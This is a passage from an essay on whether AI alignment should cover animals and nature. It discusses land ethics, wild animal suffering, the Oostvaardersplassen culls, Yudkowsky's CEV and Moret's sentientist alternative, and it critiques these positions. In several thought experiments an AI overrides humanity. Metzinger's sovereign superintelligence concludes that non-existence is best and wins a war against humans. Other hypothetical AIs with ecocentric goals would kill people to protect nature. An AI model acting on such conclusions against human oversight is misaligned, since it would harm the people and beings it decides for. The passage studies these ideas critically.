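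Callicott went further than his argument required. He called farm animals "living artifacts" and thought a herd of cattle was at least as great a blight on the landscape as a fleet of off-road vehicles. He said he saw "nothing wrong with pain", since it tells an animal that something is damaging its body. Pain is useful in this way, but a starving deer behind a fence can't act on the warning.

Callicott also applied the land ethic to people. He argued that an individual deer becomes less precious as deer become more numerous, and that the same is true of humans. He suggested that, as omnivores, we should perhaps be about twice as numerous as bears. Tom Regan, who held that every creature with a mental life and a welfare of its own has rights, replied in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that this was "environmental fascism". If a rare wildflower contributes more to the biotic community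 than one more human being does, the land ethic seems to allow killing the human to save the flower. Other moral beliefs keep people who admire Leopold from acting this way, but an AI with the land ethic as its only goal would have no such beliefs.

Mark Sagoff criticized animal liberation from an environmentalist position in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics: Bad Marriage, Quick Divorce* (1984). He argued that if animal suffering is what matters, we should want to rescue animals from the wild, where they starve, freeze and get eaten. We might then turn the national parks into humane farms and feed hungry deer in kennels. Sagoff meant this as a proposal no environmentalist could accept, and concluded that nobody could consistently belong to both movements.

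Callicott later softened his position. In *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics: Back Together Again*, Callicott (1988) borrowed Mary Midgley's idea that humans have always lived in mixed communities with domestic animals. On this view, we have duties to our families, our fellow citizens, our farm animals and the land, and the wider duties don't cancel the narrower ones. Ten years later, Callicott called the article a "palinode", or retraction, for the excesses of his "infamous essay". By then he was inclined to agree with Dale Jamieson that animal liberation is an environmental ethic. One reason to think so is that sentient animals need working ecosystems, so a person who cares only about the animals still has strong reason to protect wetlands and forests.

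In 1999 Callicott added a rule that when duties conflict, those to closer communities come first unless a wider community has a stronger interest at stake. This rule answers Regan's wildflower example. But an AI following it would have to compare a forest's interests with a person's, which it couldn't do if Cahen is right that ecosystems have no interests.

The practical conflict is also smaller than Callicott first supposed. He predicted ecological catastrophe if everyone became vegetarian, because the extra food would feed a larger human population. Since then, birth rates have fallen in most countries, including many where food has become more plentiful. Raising fewer farm animals would spare suffering and free land for wild species. Gary Varner pointed out in the 1990s that even someone who believes in animal welfare can support shooting deer if the herd would otherwise outgrow its food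 and starve. The conflict remains where the animals that die gain nothing, as when conservationists protect ground-nesting seabirds on islands by poisoning rats, which usually take days to die.

### Does suffering predominate in the wild?

Some philosophers now accept the premise behind Sagoff's absurd proposal. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995) that there is probably more suffering than enjoyment in nature, and the philosopher Oscar Horta has since developed the case from population biology. It runs as follows:

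1. Most animals belong to species that produce far more young than can survive.
2. If a population neither grows nor shrinks, each female leaves on average two offspring that live to breed.
3. The rest die young, mostly from hunger, cold, disease or predators.
4. A very short life that ends in this way contains more suffering than enjoyment.
5. So most animal lives contain more suffering than enjoyment.

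A large female cod can release several million eggs in a season. If one releases only a million a year for five years, and two of her five million eggs become breeding adults, the other 4,999,998 die before they can breed.

We need some assumptions to estimate suffering from this figure. Eggs feel nothing, but if we assume that half of them hatch, there will be 2.5 million larvae, each a few millimetres long. Nobody knows whether animals with such rudimentary brains feel anything. The New York Declaration describes consciousness as a realistic possibility in all vertebrates, but that claim is about kinds of animal and doesn't settle whether a newly hatched fish is conscious.

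If there is a 1 per cent chance that the larvae are sentient, and each takes ten seconds to die, the expected suffering is 2.5 million × 0.01 × 10 seconds, or about three days. The two survivors might live for ten years between them, so suffering does not predominate unless dying is vastly more intense than ordinary cod life. But if each larva starves over a whole day, the expected suffering rises to 25,000 days, about 68 years, and the conclusion reverses. The result depends on how long a larva takes to die and how likely it is to be sentient, and both figures are guesses.

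The calculation counts only the pain of dying. If death also harms a larva by depriving it of a future, the losses are worse. But a larva has almost no mental connection to the adult it might have become, so some philosophers would give its lost future very little weight.

Ng also argued from evolution that suffering predominates among animals. He reasoned that animals need the contrast between the pleasure of success and the pain of failure to motivate them, that feelings use energy, and that most animals fail. In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng found an error in his model, and the corrected version leaves open whether suffering or enjoyment predominates. Intuitively, if animals usually fail, evolution can save energy by making failure hurt less.

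The claim that suffering outweighs enjoyment in the wild is unproven. But there is still an enormous amount of suffering there, and an AI that cared about sentient beings would have a reason to reduce it even if there were more enjoyment.

### Should anyone stop predators?

The philosopher Jeff McMahan applied this reasoning to wolves and tigers in *The Meat Eaters* (2010). He thought we would have a moral reason to let carnivorous species die out gradually, or to alter their genes so that they ate plants, if we could do so without causing more harm than we prevented. He did not recommend trying this now, because he expected it would probably do more harm than good. But he did not think the value of a species as such could easily outweigh the suffering of its prey. Species have always come and gone, and he saw nothing sacred in those that happen to exist today.

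People often reply that we know too little to interfere. Leopold helped to kill wolves as a young man, and later described mountains that deer had stripped bare before starving, a slower death than being killed by wolves. Ignorance is an excellent reason for humans to leave wolves alone at present, but better knowledge would weaken that reason, and a global AI might know much more than we do. Even then, it would have some reason for caution, because it could still act if it later found that leaving the wolves alone was a mistake, whereas an extinct species is very hard to bring back.

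Others appeal to the autonomy of wild animals. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that wild animals form something like sovereign communities, with a right to run their lives on their own territory. Outsiders may help if they leave the community intact and don't take it over. Horta objected that a community in which nearly all the young die resembles a failed state, where we usually think outsiders may step in. Sovereignty fits elephants fairly well, since they can raise their calves and find their own food, but it is hard to see what it means for cod larvae.

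Even for elephants, the argument from autonomy rules out fewer interventions than it might seem to. Several European countries have dropped baits containing rabies vaccine for foxes, mainly to protect people. The vaccine also spared foxes a horrible disease without restricting how they lived. A sentientist AI could do a great deal of this sort without interfering with predation.

Finally, some philosophers value wildness itself. On this view, a wolf pack hunting elk is worth having because nobody designed it, and an AI that fed every wolf on cultured meat would turn the Earth into a zoo. But humans enjoy this wildness while the elk suffer for it, and we would not let wolves eat children to preserve it. A defender can say that wildness is one value among several, but then somebody has to decide how many elk deaths it justifies. The argument also counts against many plans that ecocentrists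 might like. If an AI decided where every wolf lived and how many there were, the forest might be perfectly healthy, but it would no longer be wild.

### The Oostvaardersplassen

These arguments became a practical matter at the Oostvaardersplassen, a Dutch reserve of about 5,500 hectares on land that engineers reclaimed from the water in 1968. Its managers introduced Heck cattle in 1983, konik horses in 1984 and red deer in 1992 to keep the grass short for geese. They increasingly left the animals alone, inside a fence and without wolves, and the herds grew until food ran short in winter. According to DutchNews.nl (2018), the original plan was to link the reserve to the Veluwe region, but budget cuts ended it.

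After television showed starving animals in 2010, the agriculture minister appointed a commission, ICMO2, of ecologists, vets and welfare scientists. Its report, *Natural processes, animal welfare, moral aspects and management of the Oostvaardersplassen* (2010), described a possible "moral dilemma" between the value of a natural area and the value of animal welfare. It placed the grazers "in between" wild and domesticated animals, so that managers owed them some individual care as well as a suitable habitat. The commission accepted some hunger among wild animals, but not mass starvation in conditions that people had partly created.

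The commission nevertheless advised against feeding the animals, saying this "merely defers their deaths to another year". It also didn't think a larger reserve would solve the problem of hunger, because the herds would grow to fill it. As with the cod, deaths match births when a population stops growing, and more room or more hay only raises the population size at which that happens. The commission recommended that rangers shoot animals unlikely to survive, and do so earlier in the winter.

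By late 2017, after several mild winters, the reserve held about 5,230 large grazers. Cornelissen, Beemster and Kuypers (2018), in *Vegetatie, vogels, grote herbivoren en recreatie in de Oostvaardersplassen*, the monitoring report of the state forestry service, recorded what happened between December and April:

| | Before the winter | Died | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red deer | 3,950 | 2,684 | 68% |
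| Konik horses | 1,050 | 467 | 44% |
| Heck cattle | 230 | 75 | 33% |
| All | 5,230 | 3,226 | 62% |

Rangers shot roughly 2,870 animals, or 89 per cent of those that died, nearly all because they were in poor condition. Cornelissen and his colleagues attribute the losses to a cold spell in February and March, but the winter as a whole was slightly milder than average. The herd was so close to the limit of its food supply that it could collapse without an exceptional winter.

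The public was furious. Activists tried to break into the reserve with food (DutchNews.nl, *Rangers culled nearly 3,000 animals in Oostvaardersplassen this winter*, 2018), and rangers put out 600 tonnes of hay. An official inquiry then advised cutting the herd to about 1,100. When the forestry service prepared to shoot some 1,830 more deer, three nature organisations went to court to stop it, arguing that the noise would disturb birds such as sea eagles, but they lost (DutchNews.nl, *Over half the Oostvaardersplassen deer now shot, 900 to go*, 2019). The herd eventually came down to 1,100 (NL Times, *After years of culling*). Rangers now plant trees, control animal numbers and feed the animals if necessary, though some people still want them to leave the reserve to nature (El Observador, *El experimento de la reserva holandesa que pasó de ser un santuario*, 2026).

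Suppose a sentientist AI had taken charge on 1 December 2017. It would have acted before the animals went hungry. If it held that a painless death does no harm, it would have shot most of the surplus that week, then used contraceptives to keep the herd within its winter food supply. If it held that death harms an animal by taking away its future, it would have fed all 5,230, buying hay for years, and relied on contraceptives alone to control the herd's size. In either case, it would also have had to consider how the herd's size affected the geese, voles and insects in the same fields.

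An ecocentric AI's actions would have depended on what it took the good of the reserve to be. It could not have restored the land's natural state, because the land had been under water until 1968. If it valued natural processes, it would have stopped people from shooting the animals or feeding them hay, left the carcasses to scavengers, and perhaps released wolves.

An AI that valued the marsh and its birds, the reserve's official purpose, would have shot healthy deer years earlier. The commission had found 17 of 33 bird species declining in the reserve while they held steady or increased elsewhere. It blamed water management rather than grazing. By 2018, though, Cornelissen and colleagues reported that deer and geese were eating more and more of the old marsh vegetation, and that deer paths were breaking up the reeds. Changing the water level would have helped some birds and harmed others.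 When the water was low in 2014, bitterns fell to a few breeding pairs, while bluethroats recovered at once.

The sentientist AI and the one that valued the marsh might both have chosen a herd of about 1,100, roughly the number the Dutch settled on after much misery. They would disagree again in a mild winter with plenty of grass, when the AI that valued the marsh would shoot well-fed deer to keep them from trampling the reeds. The AI that valued natural processes would have opposed both from the start.

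### A machine that prefers non-existence

Contraceptives would have prevented starvation at the Oostvaardersplassen by ensuring that fewer animals were born. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagined a superintelligence that takes this idea to its limit. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The machine understands minds and reasons about ethics better than humans do, and humans accept its authority.
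2. It is benevolent, and fully respects our interests and values.
3. Sentient beings suffer more than they realise, and almost never achieve even a neutral balance over their lives.
4. Suffering is more urgent than happiness, so preventing it comes first.
5. No being can suffer from its own non-existence.
6. Evolution has given living things an "existence bias" that stops them from seeing where this leads.
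7. So non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

Anti-natalists usually oppose births and do not call for killing, so Metzinger has in mind a peaceful end. He offers the story as a thought experiment and assigns it no probability. The story is uncomfortable because the machine's alignment has not failed, and it reaches its conclusion from compassion for all sentient beings, a value most people profess.

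No being suffers or benefits from not existing. A creature that never exists has no interests for anyone to serve, so the conclusion as stated makes little sense. The machine would have to claim that an empty world is better even though it is better for nobody, a view some philosophers hold.

The claim about the balance of good and bad in our lives is doubtful, and Metzinger concedes that it "might be false". Most people tell researchers that they are fairly satisfied. The machine would attribute this to existence bias, but a creature with a wonderful life would also want to stay alive, so the wish to live is no evidence that life is bad. For wild animals, the cod calculation and Ng's corrected model leave the question open. Better evidence might show that the machine is right, so it would be unwise to rest the whole case on denying its claim.

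Most of us agree that it is more urgent to help a person in agony than to cheer up somebody who is already content. This gives suffering some priority over happiness, but it does not follow that no amount of happiness could make up for suffering. People go through labour to have children, and accept that they will grieve for those they love. Metzinger himself asks whether the priority would be absolute or relative. If the priority is only moderate, and lives are good on balance, the argument fails.

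The machine also assumes that it can't make lives better. Metzinger considers a happier scenario in which it changes human brains so that our lives are worth living, but he thinks we would still be surrounded by "an ocean of self-conscious creatures" that it probably could not liberate. Yet a machine that could end all births among those creatures could presumably help them in less drastic ways, such as preventing disease or lowering the birth rate in species that lose most of their young.

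The premise about bias is probably the best one to deny. Metzinger does not believe in moral facts, so his machine can't have discovered any. Its moral authority rests on knowing the facts and making our intuitions consistent. But consistency does not determine which intuition to give up when the intuition that suffering is urgent conflicts with the intuition that life should go on. The machine classes the first as a value and the second as a bias because evolution gave us the wish to live, but evolution also gave us the aversion to pain.

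An ecocentric AI would not reach Metzinger's conclusion, but only because no amount of suffering would concern it. Callicott wrote in 1980 that "if nature as a whole is good, then pain and death are also good."

How much these errors matter depends on how much power the machine has. Lukas Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, describes the machine as an AI built to help people with ethical deliberation. If it only advised us, we could find the flaw in its argument, or at least decline to act on it. Metzinger expects that humans would immediately declare war on such a machine. If the machine were sovereign, humans would lose, and a debatable ranking of suffering over happiness would settle the future of every sentient species on Earth.

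## Would an AI that is friendly to humans be friendly to other beings anyway?

Metzinger's machine went wrong while trying to be good to every sentient being. A cautious designer might therefore build an AI whose only goal is to be friendly to humans, and hope that it would treat animals and the rest of nature well too. One reason for this hope is that humans care about animals and landscapes, so a machine that does what humans want would look after them. Another is that humans can't live without a working biosphere, so a machine that protects humans has to protect the biosphere.

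In March 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, spent a week debating the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a strategy researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, judged the probability to be about 30 per cent, thinking mainly of wild animals. This is partly because he expects developers to align such an AI with something close to the values people hold now, and people with those values keep billions of hens in cages. Yudkowsky's proposal is a better test of whether an AI friendly to humans would be friendly to other beings, because it does not rely on present values.

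### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky explains coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. There is a sense in which Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition, as opposed to his decision. A CEV machine would work out the volition of humankind, roughly as follows:

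1. **Knew more.** The AI corrects people's factual mistakes. A shopper who buys eggs may picture hens in a farmyard, and the AI works out what she would want if she had seen the shed.
2. **Thought faster.** It works out what she would conclude if she had time to consider many more arguments.
3. **Were more the people we wished we were.** Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous. In fact Fred hates Steve, and also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. The AI leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
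4. **Had grown up farther together.** People change their minds by talking to one another, so the AI models those conversations too.
5. **Cohere.** The AI acts where the resulting wishes agree. This is not a simple majority vote, since a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent.

The AI would do all this with models of people's minds, and leave the people themselves as they are.

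Yudkowsky wanted a higher bar for making things happen than for preventing them. He proposed that an extrapolated wish should have less weight the harder it would be to explain to people today, and that this weight should fall faster for wishes to do something than for wishes to stop something. For example, if our distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that would be a reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill our lives with cheesecake now. Later in the same essay, he worried that such rules might make the first version of the machine too hard to improve, and he left open whether to include them.

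The higher bar would matter a great deal for animals. The AI could close battery farms with only enough agreement to stop something, but vaccinating every fox on a continent would require enough agreement for a large positive programme that most people have never thought about. A CEV machine might therefore end cruelty on farms and leave wild animals much as they are.

Where people's wishes don't cohere at all, the AI should leave things alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account of the idea, uses pizza toppings as an example. Nearly everyone would want a Friendly AI to stop a rogue machine from killing them, but people would go on disagreeing about toppings, so the AI should not interfere with what they eat. It is not obvious whether the AI should also stay out of the choice when the topping is ham, which requires killing a pig.

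Yudkowsky listed keeping chimpanzees in cages among the normal practices that people might one day regard as they now regard slavery. He also suggested that the machine should start from existing humans and let their extrapolated majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees later. CEV could therefore include animals, provided that humans would choose to admit them.

### Why extrapolate only humans?

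On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues against extrapolating the wishes of other mammals from the start. We might be wrong to think that mammals matter, in which case building them in could be a permanent mistake. If they do matter, people who knew more would see this, and the AI would act on it.

Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be terrible. Yudkowsky imagines other animals outvoting us and choosing a world in which they become "God-Emperors" and rule over still other animals, who suffer. A commenter on *Moral Alignment*, an online post in favour of aligning AI with the good of all sentient beings, asked whether anyone would prefer a CEV that was half human and half spider. Spiders seem to put a high value on wrapping their prey in silk and dissolving it from the inside.

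Yudkowsky's third reason is that some people don't care about animals, and those who do have no special right to decide for everyone else. If each living person gets an equal share of influence, people who care about animals can use theirs to protect animals. "Everyone now alive" is also a simple rule that people who disagree about almost everything else might all accept before anyone knows the result.

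Yudkowsky concedes that the first two reasons prove too much, because the people building the machine could also use them to justify extrapolating only their own wishes. They could say that they might be wrong to care about the rest of humanity, and that the rest of humanity's extrapolated wishes might be horrible. The argument therefore depends on the third reason, which is that other mammals aren't sponsoring the project, can't withdraw their support and won't start a fight over who rules the world.

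But babies can't do any of this either, and neither can tribes who have never heard of AI. Yudkowsky includes them because ignoring powerless living people seems unfair, because they will be present in the future that the machine shapes, because their relatives might take offence, and because including them keeps the boundary simple. A hen is also alive and powerless, and hens will probably be present in that future. She has no relatives who could complain, but plenty of humans would complain for her. Only simplicity favours leaving her out, because a rule that includes "every sentient being" is much harder to apply when nobody knows exactly which beings are sentient.

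In the discussion of *Moral Alignment*, one defender of extrapolating only humans' values accused critics of confusing morality with game theory. The defender argued that the choice of whose values to extrapolate depends on whose cooperation the builders need, and that the result will reflect the concern of anyone who cares about animals. Another defender added that if vegans insist on including animals, others will insist on including God, trees or their ancestors, and nobody will agree.

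This is a serious argument, but it may not lead to an equal share for each human. Builders need the cooperation of presidents and investors more than that of villagers, so real bargaining would probably give the powerful much more than an equal share. A reader's comment on Arbital makes a similar point. Some people would want to weight everyone by present influence, others would want to include everyone who has ever lived, and no option is so natural that the others must be rejected.

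Even if drawing the line at humans is the best treaty available, the reasons for it concern peace between humans and don't show that it would be good for hens. It would be good for hens only if extrapolated humans cared enough about them.

### Would people care enough?

Yudkowsky expects that a small minority could protect animals. He reasons from Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each party has limited influence and can use most of it on the issues it cares about most. Suppose that 5 per cent of people oppose cages with a strength of 20 each, while the other 95 per cent prefer cheap eggs with a strength of 0.5 each. Per hundred people, the opponents' total is 5 × 20 = 100 and the egg buyers' is 95 × 0.5 = 47.5, so the cages are removed. If the egg buyers' strength were 2 each, their total would be 190 and the cages would remain.

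A superintelligence could probably make perfect eggs without hens, so most people would have almost no reason to want cages. This makes Yudkowsky's optimism about farms fairly plausible. The argument is weaker when the suffering is part of what people want. Someone who loves wilderness where real wolves hunt real elk may not accept a substitute, and might want the same on a thousand other planets.

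The parliamentary model also has a flaw that Thomas Cederborg pointed out and Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2023. In Bostrom's original version, bargaining starts from a lottery in which each party has a chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people would like to create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best alternative is good. For everybody else, the lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. They would do better to give the 1 per cent all the resources in exchange for being left in peace. Designers can choose a different starting point, and Yudkowsky agrees that they should. But a rule that lets a few people with strong feelings save the hens also has to stop a few others with equally strong feelings from tormenting them.

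In 2004 Yudkowsky worried that only 20 per cent of people might be nice after extrapolation. The rest might then pass a rule letting anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing by it. He later proposed a check by the people who had contributed to the project. If their own extrapolated wishes rejected humanity's CEV as too horrible, the AI would run it again without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore the welfare of others if given unchecked power. If the contributors' wishes rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. The check helps animals only if the contributors care about them. Humans already have more or less unchecked power over hens, so if "others" included hens, the second round might have to leave out a large part of many people's wishes.

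In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret argues that human concern for animals may well stay weak. People care most about those who are close and similar to them, and reflection might not change that. They also cause enormous suffering on factory farms for the small benefit of a taste they like. Moret argues that if men had treated women this way for as long, we would be much more worried about an AI that extrapolated only men's values.

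The record on farms is evidence, but it doesn't settle the matter. Most people who buy cheap chicken have never seen where it comes from and prefer not to think about it, and many say they would be upset if they did. CEV corrects this kind of ignorance and evasion. But reflection doesn't always widen sympathy. Kant thought about ethics at length and still held that we owe animals nothing directly. The third step of CEV also depends on who we wish we were, and a person who wishes he were braver or kinder to his wife may not wish he cared more about fish.

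The computer scientist Stuart Russell, as Moret reports, makes a different case for relying on humans. He suggests that human preferences already include the well-being of animals, and that an AI would pursue those preferences less short-sightedly than people do. He also doubts that humans should build a machine that cares more about animals than they do. The first point, like Yudkowsky's, depends on how strong those preferences are. The second is reasonable if the machine is our servant, but it gives no assurance that animals would be treated well.

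### Giving animals a vote

Moret proposes an alternative, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition (SCEV), which changes only the answer to Baum's question of standing. The AI would extrapolate the volition of every sentient being, including future ones, instead of existing humans alone, and act on what they would all agree in wanting. Moret would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, which covers almost all vertebrates, many invertebrates and possible digital minds (conscious programs). He thinks excluding them is unfair in the same way as extrapolating the volition of only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI.

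Moret also argues from the risk of astronomical suffering, meaning far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. A civilisation with a superintelligence might spread through space and take wild animals to other planets because people find nature beautiful, or carry microbes there that eventually evolve into creatures that suffer. It might run detailed simulations of the past that include simulated factory farms. It might also fill its own software with small programs that feel pain, because pain is useful for controlling them.

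Moret gives three reasons why the victims would probably not be human. Digital minds are easy to copy. Wild animals keep breeding and starving even if nobody intervenes, whereas humans would resist or escape. And we can usually tell when a human is in pain, but might be unsure about a program or an insect. He argues that even a small chance of human-only CEV leading to suffering on this scale outweighs most other considerations.

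Under SCEV, humans might still start such a disaster. But once the victims existed, the AI would have to include their volitions, almost all of which would be violently opposed to the suffering, so the AI would stop it.

It matters when the AI starts to take new minds into account. If it had to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create trillions of digital minds that wanted only, say, to count to three, and satisfy them all using almost no resources. Moret's AI would instead decide at each moment on the basis of those who already existed. They would know that any new minds would get a say later, so they would not let the AI create vast numbers of minds like these.

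That works only if existing beings agree about which newcomers would be a problem. A coalition that was narrowly losing might gain by creating allies. The number of existing beings is also a problem, since biologists estimate that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, roughly 2.5 million for every human. Moret doesn't say how much weight an ant's volition should have. If all volitions had equal weight, the result would be close to the coherent extrapolated volition of ants.

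He does reply to several other objections. One is that predators would want violence. He answers that their victims' wish not to suffer is stronger and that there are far more victims. This is plausible, but it means that SCEV would probably not leave the wolves and elk as they are, which ecocentrists would regard as a disaster. Another objection is that SCEV is undemocratic because most voters would reject it. He answers that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to be represented, and animals would certainly be affected. He adds that people in earlier centuries would have found it natural to leave out many powerless humans. He also rejects Yudkowsky's appeal to simplicity, since extrapolating a single person would be simpler still.

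Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, objects to CEV in general, arguing that the values of a vastly improved humanity would be so far from ours that acting on them would amount to replacing us. Moret answers that the AI improves only its models of humanity, and that we should want values far from our present ones, just as we would not want people in the Middle Ages to have fixed theirs for ever.

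Moret doesn't conclude that anyone should build SCEV. A machine that was nearly right might be much worse than one that ignored animals. If it valued digital minds but couldn't tell when they were suffering, it might create vast numbers of them in agony. A sign error might make it maximise the opposite of what all sentient beings want. People who preferred human-only CEV might also react so strongly against SCEV that animals ended up worse off. These doubts weaken the argument from astronomical suffering more than Moret allows. If a small chance of an enormous disaster is a powerful reason against CEV, it is also a powerful reason against SCEV, and nobody knows which is more likely to cause one.

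### What would a pig want if it knew more?

SCEV also requires a pig to have an extrapolated volition, which it may not have. Some cases are easy. If a pig is walking towards mouldy feed and there is good feed behind the fence, we can say that it wants the good feed in the same sense that Fred wants box B. How to learn a pig's ordinary preferences is a separate and more practical question.

Working out what a pig would want if it knew more is harder when the pig would need new concepts. Suppose a lorry is coming to take it to slaughter. The pig has no concept of a slaughterhouse, and perhaps none of its own death. To work out what it would want if it knew, the AI has to give its model of the pig the ability to think about the distant future. Should the model also understand farming, or have views about fairness to other pigs? With enough additions, the model will have opinions on almost anything,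 but these may come from the additions rather than from the pig.

The later steps of CEV are even harder to apply to a pig. The AI would have to work out what the pig would want if it were more the pig it wished it were, but as far as anybody knows, pigs don't wish to be better pigs, so the AI would have nothing to extrapolate. "Grown up farther together" also assumes that the pig grows up with others, and the result might depend on whether the AI models those others as pigs or humans. Humans would have to make these choices.

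Yudkowsky noticed a similar problem with babies. If an AI extrapolated only what is in a six-month-old's mind, it might produce a strange super-infant instead of an adult, because the idea that babies should become adults is in their genes and their parents' minds, not in their own. We can at least appeal to the adults that babies normally become, but pigs never become able to discuss the matter.

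Moret admits that we have no idea what a squirrel's extrapolated volition would look like, but replies that humans can't work out their own either, and that the AI would have to improve its models of both. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that pigs are too stupid to take part. But humans have opinions about what would improve them. A woman can say that she would like to be less jealous, and the AI can start from there. With a pig, the AI would have to rely on someone else's opinion of what would make the pig better.

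A more modest version seems possible. By Yudkowsky's rule, a remote extrapolation should count for little in favour of an action, but may still count against one. An AI could ignore the pig's hypothetical opinions about the galaxy and still respect the pig's objections to pain, fear and confinement, which need hardly any extrapolation. This would be closer to protecting animals' interests than to giving them votes. It would also rule out the God-Emperors, since no animal would get power from wishes it has never had.

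### The argument from human dependence

The other argument for leaving non-human beings out of the goal avoids all this, since it doesn't matter whether people care about whales or what pigs want. In its simplest form, Korecki's derivation has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Harming the biosphere harms humans.
2. AI should not harm humans.
3. So AI should not harm the biosphere.

The argument is attractive because almost everybody accepts its second premise. Korecki doesn't ask anyone to believe that forests have rights, and he acknowledges that the argument is anthropocentric.

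He supports the first premise by comparing the biosphere to a body. An injury to one organ can injure another, and an injury to the whole organism will eventually harm all its organs. In the same way, humans depend on cycles that renew their oxygen, water and crops. This is clearly true as a general claim, and an AI that cared about humans would have strong reasons to prevent the collapse of fisheries or the loss of pollinating insects.

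Korecki's conclusion, however, requires the premise to hold for every harm to the biosphere, and the comparison doesn't show that. Damage to one organ "can" harm another, but it doesn't always. Patients usually live well after surgeons remove an appendix or a gall bladder.

The second premise also needs careful wording. If it forbids every harm to any human, the AI can't close a failing cod fishery, because deckhands would lose their wages. If it forbids only net harm to humans, the AI can drain a marsh whenever the farmland is worth more to people than the marsh was, so the derivation protects nature only as far as that benefits people.

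### What human needs leave out

The Devils Hole pupfish lives in a single flooded cavern in Nevada, and biologists usually count no more than a few hundred. If it died out, nobody would go hungry. The usual reason for saving every species is that we don't know which ones we can spare. Like the case for leaving wolves alone, this reason weakens as knowledge grows, and an AI might know quite well which those are. People would be sad to lose the pupfish, but then its protection would depend on what humans value and how much. The extinction might not even count as harm under Korecki's own definition, because the biosphere could support almost as many living beings without the pupfish as with it.

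Farmed animals do even worse under this rule. Korecki objects to industrial farming because it harms the biosphere, as current farms certainly do. But his argument doesn't depend on how the animals feel, so his objection would disappear if the sheds ran on clean power and the feed came from vats. The rule might even favour cages, since caged hens usually need less feed and land per egg than free-range ones.

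It also depends on the state of technology. Factories already fix nitrogen that soil bacteria once had to supply, and desalination plants make fresh water without rain. If machines could do everything that forests and insects do for us, the first premise would be false, and the AI would no longer have a reason to protect them.

Korecki says that technology gives us "a false sense of independence" from nature, and so far he is right. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona with its own farm, forest and miniature ocean. The oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in, and most of the pollinating insects died out. But a superintelligence is the technology most likely to make us truly independent of nature. The argument is therefore weaker for powerful AI systems, which could do the most damage to the biosphere, than for weak ones, which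 couldn't replace it.

Korecki's second argument could avoid relying on humans' dependence on nature. If the biosphere has moral rights, harming it is wrong whatever the effect on humans, but he doesn't try to show that it has such rights. In case it has none, he also appeals to Kant's rule that we should act only on principles we could want everyone to follow. If everyone harmed the biosphere, human life would become impossible, and so would all moral action. This version relies on humans' dependence on nature again, so it has the same gaps.

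The version with rights would protect the pupfish's cavern, and possibly the pupfish. But Korecki recognizes that it contains no rule against harming people, so an AI might kill humans because they damage the biosphere. He answers that humans are an integral part of the biosphere, so harming them is also ruled out. Yet by his own account, death does not harm the biosphere as long as its cycles continue. His answer therefore protects humanity as a whole, but would still allow an AI to kill many people.

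## How could an AI find out what a non-human being wants or needs?

Humans can tell an AI what they want, and the main alignment methods rely on this. A pig can't say what it wants, so an AI meant to respect its dislike of pain and confinement would face Baum's question of measurement, because it would have to learn about that dislike in some other way.

### The rater is human

Developers align most language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) describes in three stages. First, developers train the model on example answers people wrote. People then rank several answers to the same question, and developers train a second model, the reward model, on these rankings. Finally, the language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

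If a farmer asks an AI whether to burn off his calves' horn buds without anaesthetic, one answer might recommend an anaesthetic and another might call it a needless expense. A human rater chooses between them, and the calves affect her choice only through what she knows about calves and how much she cares about them. She may not be free to follow her own opinion, because raters work to "a policy that tells them what to prefer", according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). Some developers have another AI do part of the rating, but that AI applies principles that people wrote.

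The ratings are doubtful even as a record of what humans think. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' responses often represent no real preference, especially on complex questions about values, and suggests checking whether a person's answers are consistent. Someone who has never thought about how shrimps die will probably make up an answer on the spot. Developers can also train a model on documents that express compassion for animals, as Brazilek and Tidmarsh did in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), but this too gives animals no direct input.

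Soenke Ziesche's *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* (2021) proposes giving an AI all the kinds of data that animal welfare scientists use and letting it work out what is good for each kind of animal, instead of relying on human raters. The AI would get the raw data and not just the scientists' conclusions, because Ziesche expects people to be biased by their desire for animals' meat, milk, fur and land.

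Drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, Ziesche says an AI might carry out somebody's expressed intentions, follow the preferences that their behaviour reveals, or serve their interests whatever they say or do. For animals, Ziesche links expressed intentions to communication, revealed preferences to behaviour, and interests to measurements of the body.

### What an animal chooses and what it will pay

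In a choice test, researchers offer an animal two or more things and record which it takes. Biologists have used such tests to study which surroundings, food and company prawns prefer, according to *A review of behavioral testing in decapod shrimp (Caridea) and prawns (Dendrobranchiata)*.

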